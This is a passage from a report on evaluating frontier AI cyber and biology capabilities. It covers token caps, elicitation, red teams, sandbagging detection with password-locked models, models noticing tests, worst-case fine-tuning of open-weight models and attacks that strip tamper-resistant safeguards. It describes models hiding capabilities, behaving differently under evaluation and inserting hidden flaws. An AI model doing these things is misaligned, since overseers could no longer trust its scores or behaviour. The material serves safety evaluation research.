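The more serious problem is that even the longest tasks are now too easy without the cap. Mythos Preview solved all six of them on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because the fitted curve has no clear point at which success drops to 80%. Because the cap now adds difficulty that the tasks lack, the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens rather than how hard a task it can finish.

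In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated horizons at several budgets, using a statistical fit that limits extreme values. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The most capable models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

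The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the low cap, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a fixed low cap understates their capability by more with each release.

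### When repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests a success rate of about 30% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. A model with a 10% success rate per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and needs 29 attempts to reach 95%. A low success rate can therefore offer little reassurance if an attacker can make dozens of attempts.

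The formula fails when attempts are not independent. Suppose a model always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70. Its average success rate is 30%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts at each task would solve about 97 of them, but the model would still solve only 30. The value p has to be the success rate of repeated attempts on one target, not an average over many targets. Even on one target, ten attempts may all depend on the same flaw, and they will all fail if the owner has fixed it. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises as the attempts go on.

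The effect of extra attempts also depends on whether they come out of the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Shorter attempts are each less likely to succeed, so a tester shouldn't take p from long runs and apply it to short ones.

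The formula counts an attack as successful if any attempt works, which assumes that the attacker can tell which one did. A hacker usually can, by checking whether a stolen password opens the account. Someone with ten candidate laboratory protocols may have no safe or cheap way to find the good one. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for someone who can't tell which answer is right, because it gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the run. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a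 worse one.

An automated judge can also inflate the score by accepting wrong answers, and the risk grows with the number of attempts. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers, ten failed attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. McFadyen and colleagues checked the judge for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would add at most about half a point to the score, far less than the 19-point gain they observed.

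Finally, a real attacker may not get a second try. Suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and shut the attacker out for good when they do. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is:

> p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

If p is 0.3 and defenders always catch the attacker after a failed attempt, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If defenders catch half of the failures, the attacker succeeds 46% of the time, and if they catch a tenth, 81% of the time. The Last Ones has no defenders, so it provides no estimate of d. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can also move on to another after getting caught, which makes the original formula more accurate.

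### Does the open-weight lag depend on the budget?

Budgets also matter to claims about how far the best closed models lead open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Defenders want to know how long they have before open-weight models match today's best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

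The two ends of that range come from tests with very different budgets. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model even when it was current.

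The tasks changed along with the budget, so these results don't show that the lag grows with the budget. AISI reports a partial check in a footnote. When it raised the limit on its narrow tasks 20-fold, to 50 million tokens, and used its full set of 96, each open model still matched the same closed one. The larger budget made no visible difference to the lag on these short tasks.

On the range, it did make a difference. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. An evaluator who stopped both models at that point would have called them equal. The better model's lead appears only when the task is long enough and the budget large enough for it to keep going. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributes the remaining gap for Kimi K3, a later open-weight model,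 less to basic security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

The choice of statistic can also change the measured lag by months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average and finished it once in 10 attempts, all within 100 million tokens. Its average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. But Opus 4.6 never finished the range, and if the lag is measured from the first model that did, Mythos Preview, it is little more than three months.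 The most capable US models were still well ahead, with an average of 28.5 steps.

Models given the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would narrow the gap on tasks where V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but they would help little on a range where every run stalls at the same step. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter than its estimate.

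### A low cap, a high cap or both

A fixed low cap lets evaluators compare models over several years. Once developers retire old models, nobody can rerun them at a higher budget, so an evaluator who raises the cap can no longer compare new models with the retired ones. A low cap also uses less compute per attempt, which allows more tasks and more repeats. But the comparison is less useful once the newest models score close to 100% even under the cap, as they do on AISI's longest tasks. Adding harder tasks is a better remedy for that than raising the cap, though experts need time to build them.

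The case for a high token cap is stronger when the claim is that a model falls short of a danger threshold, because attackers have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. In the March 2026 study, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An evaluator pays much more in total because it runs many tasks, with repeats. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that saves money by ending tests once their estimates are precise or stable enough.

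Irregular suggests choosing the cap by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at low caps because very short runs almost never succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for an attacker with many interchangeable targets. Someone who wants to get into one particular laboratory might pay far more, so a safety claim needs a cap based on the money and time the threat model assumes the attacker has.

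The evaluator can report results at both caps from one set of runs, since the log of a long run also shows whether the model had succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. A report might read: "24% at 2.5 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, still rising by 10 points per tenfold increase; 60% of failed runs used the whole budget." The low figure belongs in comparisons with older models, and the high one in the decision about a threshold. Many publications omit even the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported benchmark results and found that 42 gave no limit.

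If the curve is still rising at the highest affordable cap, the evaluator can extrapolate it to estimate how much compute the model would need to reach the threshold. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate continued, the model would reach a threshold of 60% at about 2.4 billion tokens, which would cost around $2,000 at the Opus price. The 30-point margin at 50 million tokens would then protect only against attackers who cannot spend $2,000 on an attempt. This extrapolation extends more than five doublings beyond the data, and the curve could flatten or steepen over that range, so it is a reason to pay for a few longer runs before relying on the margin.

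## Getting the model's best performance

A larger token budget helps only if the prompts, tools and scaffold let the model use it. A developer who claims that a model falls short of a threshold therefore has to work on elicitation and show how much that work changed the score.

### Running an elicitation experiment

AISI standardised its own practice in mid-2025. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Its checklist for researchers includes a baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study, and precautions against leaks between development and measurement tasks. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

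Suppose a tester has 80 cyber tasks and an alarm level of 60%. The tester starts with a helpful-only model and reads some transcripts to check that it really attempts the tasks. The tester then splits the tasks into 40 for development and 40 for the final measurement. Near-duplicates have to go in the same half, or the tester will tune the prompts on tasks almost identical to those in the final measurement. The tester then does a short pilot run to find broken tools and to see how much scores vary between repeats, and uses that variation to decide how many repeats to run.

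The baseline is a plain set-up, such as one with only the task description and a command line. Comparing the final score with the baseline shows how much the tester's work added. The tester then tries to beat the baseline on the development tasks. AISI's examples of how to do this include writing prompts that break a task into parts, adding tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

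After each round, the tester reads the failed runs and sorts them by cause. A real attacker could install a missing software package in a few minutes, so the tester can fix that kind of fault in any run, including those in the final measurement. Giving up too early is a weakness of the model. The tester can try to reduce it on the development tasks, but not once the final measurement begins, because helping the model through individual runs would mean supplying part of the answer.

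Suppose the plain set-up solves 12 of the 40 held-out tasks (30%) and the tuned one solves 20 (50%). The margin below the alarm level has then shrunk from 30 points to 10. The tuned set-up might also solve 26 of the development tasks (65%), which would be above the alarm level, but that score is too high because the tester chose the prompts that happened to suit those tasks.

The last step is to record how many people worked on improving the model's performance and for how long, what they knew about the subject, what they tried, and how much each change helped. AISI asks its researchers to report failed ideas as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures and shows outsiders how widely the team searched. If the final week of work brought no improvement, the team has probably run out of ideas, but another team might have better ones.

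### How the set-up can change a ranking

Elicitation methods transfer poorly between models, so a scaffold that suits one can hold another back. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the organisation ARC Prize, is one example. The games come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. It is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test in November 2026, but only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable leads by about 9 points when both models use the standard set-up.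 Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would instead put Astra 21 points ahead.

The comparison behind that 21-point lead is unfair because Fable scored its 79% without a scaffold adapted to it. Some evidence suggests that Claude models would also gain from one. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that the older Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands scaffold, compared with an official score of about 30%. If suitable scaffolds bring both companies' models close to 100%, the test can no longer show which model is better at these games, although it can still show which needs less help.

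OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a scaffold can have such a large effect. The researchers found it strange that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on these games. They read its attempts and found that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

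Some of Sol's apparent lead over Opus 5 could come from the choice of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while The Decoder lists Opus 5 at 30.2%. With the official scaffold, Sol had also scored higher on the public games than its overall official score.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on both kinds of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on a set of games that are not public, at each level of reasoning effort that a user can choose:

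| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal with the standard scaffold but makes almost no difference with the adapted one. On games that the model solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one, so extra compute does not explain that scaffold's higher scores.

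Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. People widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the higher figure depends on the adapted scaffold. With ARC Prize's own scaffold, the score still rose greatly, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal help, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Anyone claiming that one model leads another should specify which score they mean. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold should rest on the higher score, unless the attackers in the threat model couldn't obtain or build the better scaffold.

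### A red team as a stand-in for the attacker

No amount of tuning can prove that there is no better set-up, but failed elicitation is still evidence of safety if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out this argument in detail. The developer can't run its test with the people who might misuse the model, so it hires a group of testers, called a red team, to play the attackers.

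Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. The claim then depends on a comparison of labour and skill, which outsiders can check.

AISI notes that attackers differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A red team of software engineers might write excellent prompts for a biology task but fail to recognise a useful answer. An attacker with a doctorate in virology could get further, even with worse prompts.

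It is also harder for a red team to outperform a large population of attackers, because no red team is more capable than the whole community of people who experiment with models. Redwood Research answers that this community publishes its methods, so the red team can use them as soon as a lone terrorist can. This is a good answer for attackers who rely on published methods, but it doesn't cover a state laboratory that develops its own and keeps them secret.

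Even a sound comparison can go out of date if someone later builds a much better scaffold, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast such improvements or repeat the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation protects people only while the developer can still restrict the model, which it cannot do once outsiders have the weights.

Finally, the red team works on test tasks that stand in for the real harm, so someone has to extrapolate from the test results to the harm itself. This is easiest to justify when the test tasks are simpler components of the harmful task. If skilled people cannot get the model to do one essential step, they are unlikely to get it to do the whole task, unless an attacker can do that step without the model.

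### Bounding what the model might do unprompted

The stand-in argument covers what people can get out of a model. A model might also do something dangerous because of a situation it meets in ordinary use, without anyone trying to elicit it. For example, an agent that maintains a company's software might insert a hidden flaw. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem because the red team's skill is no longer the main issue. The model may perform worse for the red team than in real use, and the developer has to show that it doesn't.

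One way to get a model's best performance is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that it isn't underperforming. The developer first lists the reasons it might underperform, though the list could be incomplete. The model might be deliberately hiding an ability, still have some aversion to harmful tasks, or be copying how a person would respond instead of using its own best approach. The developer then argues that helpful-only training has removed most of these causes. This is plausible for a general aversion to harm, which would show up during training whenever a dangerous task came up, but less plausible for underperformance on only a few important tests, which may never appear during training.

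The developer then has to argue that this remaining kind of underperformance is unlikely. Redwood Research names three types of evidence: the model cannot come up with the idea of underperforming, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Redwood Research judged when it published this argument that models could barely reason in this way, but that judgement is now out of date because recent models often consider whether they are in a test. The other two types still help for skills with a predictable trend, but they are weak for a new skill, where nobody knows what score to expect.

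The alternative is to train the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. This works if a model that underperforms in the test would also underperform in training, where the training can correct it. That may not be true when there are few tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training may not correct the problem.

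Training can also fail because the examples are poor. People usually write them, and a model's best method may be quite different from a person's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Training might also leave some underperformance in place if it is rare, because removing it would improve the training score very little.

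These premises are hard to settle by argument. Redwood Research recommends testing the elicitation method on models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform, to see whether the method recovers an ability they know the models have.

### Catching deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its true capabilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic believes a model could do this on a human's instructions or on its own initiative, perhaps to improve its chances of being deployed or reduce the monitoring it faces.

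AISI worked with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to test ten ways of detecting or removing sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as a contest between two teams of three or four people. In the main round, a red team prepared five models. Two scored lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. AISI's rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test. Using a password lets researchers know what the model can really do. *The Elicitation Game*, another study of elicitation methods, also used passwords to reveal hidden abilities.

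The benign models could have strange habits, such as switching languages, as long as their scores stayed within 5 points of the original model's. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then 80 more in which it could train them on up to 16 correct demonstrations. The researchers tried some methods only afterwards, when they already knew the answers.

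| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed a sandbagging model and raised false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Unreliable |
| Prompting with user personas | Did not help |
| Probes for deception (simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity) | Correctly pointed to one sandbagging model on many tests, but raised false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | Promising, but only after the contest |
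| Adding random noise inside the model | Promising, but only after the contest |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into simpler features | Promising, but only after the contest |
| Training on the same kind of task as the test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but also raised some benign models' scores |
| Training on other kinds of task | Ineffective |
| Training against refusals | Ineffective |

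Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. With training, it caught both sandbagging models but still flagged all three benign ones, so it got two out of five right, the same score it would have got by flagging every model without investigating.

The result is more encouraging if the goal is to measure a capability rather than detect sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the same kind of test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some benign models improved too, so an improvement doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. This matters little for a safety evaluation, which should compare the higher score with the threshold. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a model a complex skill, so a large gain probably comes mostly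 from ability the model already had. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging in the short term.

A single demonstration may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-trained models may be easier to restore. Both of their sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear correct answers. A single demonstration might help much less with a cyber attack that takes 15 hours and can be carried out in many ways.

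### Models that suspect a test

A model can treat a test differently only if it notices the test, and recent models often do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules to finish a task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found that this model voiced more suspicion of being tested than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

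The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was convinced or acted differently as a result. A narrower measure from Anthropic comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, so readers cannot tell which way to correct the results or by how much.

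Models also suspect they are being tested when they are not. OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suspicion was far more common in the test, but a model that acted on it would also treat some real work as a test.

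OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect, which is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them even though its absolute rates did not match those in real use.

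These findings concern behaviour, and capability evaluations raise a somewhat different worry. A cyber challenge with a hidden password is obviously a test, and people try hard on obvious tests. Knowing it is being tested lowers a model's capability score only if the model also has a reason to do badly, such as a belief that a high score would lead to restrictions. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low, but much stronger evidence that evaluators can no longer dismiss sandbagging by assuming a model wouldn't realise it was in a test.

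### Signs that a score is too low

Most under-elicitation has more ordinary causes than sandbagging, and an evaluator can often spot it in the results, for example when a score falls below the trend. OpenAI's researchers looked into the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold because Sol's result was so far out of line with its other abilities. In the table of GPT-6 Astra's scores, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the standard scaffold, which is odd enough to justify reading the transcripts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging because the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. A drop that small could easily be chance. Rerunning both models with the same set-up and more repeats would show whether the drop is real, and training the new model on a few correct demonstrations would show whether it can do better.

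Refusals can also pull a score down unnoticed. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 questions, gets 18 right and refuses the other 20. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 36%. Leaving them out gives 60%, but the refused questions may be harder than the rest. Without refusals, the score could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. If the threshold is 60%, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would reach it, and needs to rerun the questions on a helpful-only model.

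Tool errors are common in long tasks. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic on biology trials of Mythos 5.2 in which teams of participants reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to the product and its tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. An evaluator can count how many failed runs contained a tool fault, fix the faults and repeat those runs. If a third of the failures disappear, the original score was more useful for finding bugs in the set-up than for measuring the model's ability.

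The last sign is a large gain from a small change to the prompt. If adding a sentence that tells the model to check its work raises its score on held-out tasks from 35% to 50%, the first prompt was clearly far from the best, and the second may be too. The evaluator can try ten reasonable prompts on the development tasks, then run the best one and a typical one on the held-out tasks. If their scores differ by 15 points, a reported margin of 10 points could disappear once someone outside the company writes a better prompt.

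## Testing models whose weights others can change

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a mistaken test result by adding filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. It loses those options once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models it released that August.

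Testing only the released version can therefore suggest a safety margin that doesn't exist. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. When OpenAI retrained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored the experts.

The margin also has to last much longer. A closed model's margin has to hold only until the developer's next round of tests, but an open-weight model's has to hold for as long as people keep copies, including against training methods and scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Suppose that removing a safeguard costs $800,000 today and that the cost halves every year. In three years it will cost $100,000, which far more people can afford, and the developer will have no way to respond. A tester can allow for this by using a bigger budget and better methods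 than today's attackers have.

Few developers of open-weight models seem to have tested them with the safeguards removed before gpt-oss. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures gave no indication that developers were doing this comprehensively.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, so its team was probably more capable than most real attackers.

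The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, the team then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest below expert level. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

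OpenAI tested whether the retrained model reached the company's "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the retrained model mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had already judged to be below High. It also compared the retrained model with human experts in biology and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

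In biology, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four benchmarks, by a single point. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. On four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The model came within 3 points of o3 on the professional challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after retraining.

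That conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

The cybersecurity result also seems less likely to last than the biology result. Most failures came from general weaknesses that a better scaffold might reduce, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues tried a few other methods, none of which added more than four points, but they acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for an intruder on a live network.

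### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before release. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on protocol debugging and built a troubleshooting test from protocols not available online. It also replaced an outdated virology test, tried a stronger scaffold in cybersecurity, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

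OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. One was to run every evaluation with a scaffold that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI expected this to add little. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA, a protocol test, in its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a larger gap.

The third was to measure a closed and an open model working together, with the open model answering whatever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair point about those questions, but closed models are much more likely to refuse a real attacker's requests. The study therefore did not establish how much an unrestricted model would help someone who also uses a stronger, restricted one.

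Under the terms of the review, a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain (METR, 2025). A reviewer who thought the study needed three months of data collection could not have recommended that.

### Comparing a release with models already public

Because OpenAI could do little after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than before to comparing the model with those already public. This comparison measures the risk that a release adds, which is small if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

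The assessed risk of releasing a model's weights depends partly on which other open-weight models are available, so it can change even when the model does not. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available to it at the time, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. Before OpenAI had finished testing, other companies released two stronger models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, which made its release look less risky.

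The comparison also favoured gpt-oss, since OpenAI did not retrain the rival models and gave them fewer tools. This makes it more convincing that gpt-oss barely improved on them. But the rivals' scores also understate what an attacker could already do with them, so the comparison is a poor guide to the total risk from public models.

The greatest weakness of comparing a new release with the best public model is that it allows slow drift. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60%, the best public model scores 40%, and developers accept a new release if it beats that model by no more than 3 points. After seven releases, the best public model could score 61% without any release breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. Random error makes the problem worse. Some of their tests have confidence intervals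 several points wide, so a real gain of 3 points could look like no gain.

A developer can limit drift by also comparing each release with a fixed limit and with the best model that was public on a fixed earlier date. Comparison with the latest public model would still help justify releasing a model well below the limit, but it would not justify releasing one that crosses it.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

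A developer can try to make safeguards hard to remove instead of assuming that attackers will remove them. Two methods published in 2024 seemed promising. RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, which aims to remove weapons-related knowledge from a model and stop the model from relearning it. TAR's designers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps (individual updates to the weights) in tests with 28 simulated attackers.

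Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests overturned both claims. They first varied the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The RepNoise tests had used a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as a run on a model without the defence.

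TAR had a similar problem. Its designers reported that two attacks left the model at 25% on a multiple-choice test, the score expected from guessing, and that a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. An attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest, so the maximum matters more than the average. If each run has a one-in-five chance of breaking a safeguard, a tester has an 80% chance of missing the problem with one run and a 33% chance with five.

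Other changes were just as minor. The attacks were more reliable with a widely used training program than with the designers' own software, and slightly different training settings turned an unreliable attack into a consistent one. With the first version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's ordinary chat format raised its score from about 25% to more than 45% without any retraining, so the model still had some of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

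A later version of TAR fixed the problem with the chat format but often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A badly damaged model will also score poorly on dangerous questions, so a test of durability has to include harmless ones.

Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a stated threat model, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

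Later researchers tested a wider range of attacks, including some that need no retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simple, well-known attacks that need no retraining on newer defences. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful retraining is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity using far fewer resources. A safeguard that passes every retraining test could therefore still fail against these attacks.

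### Leaving the knowledge out

Another possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The strictest filter used a list of biology terms and removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered model about topics related to biological weapons, but did about as well on general tests.

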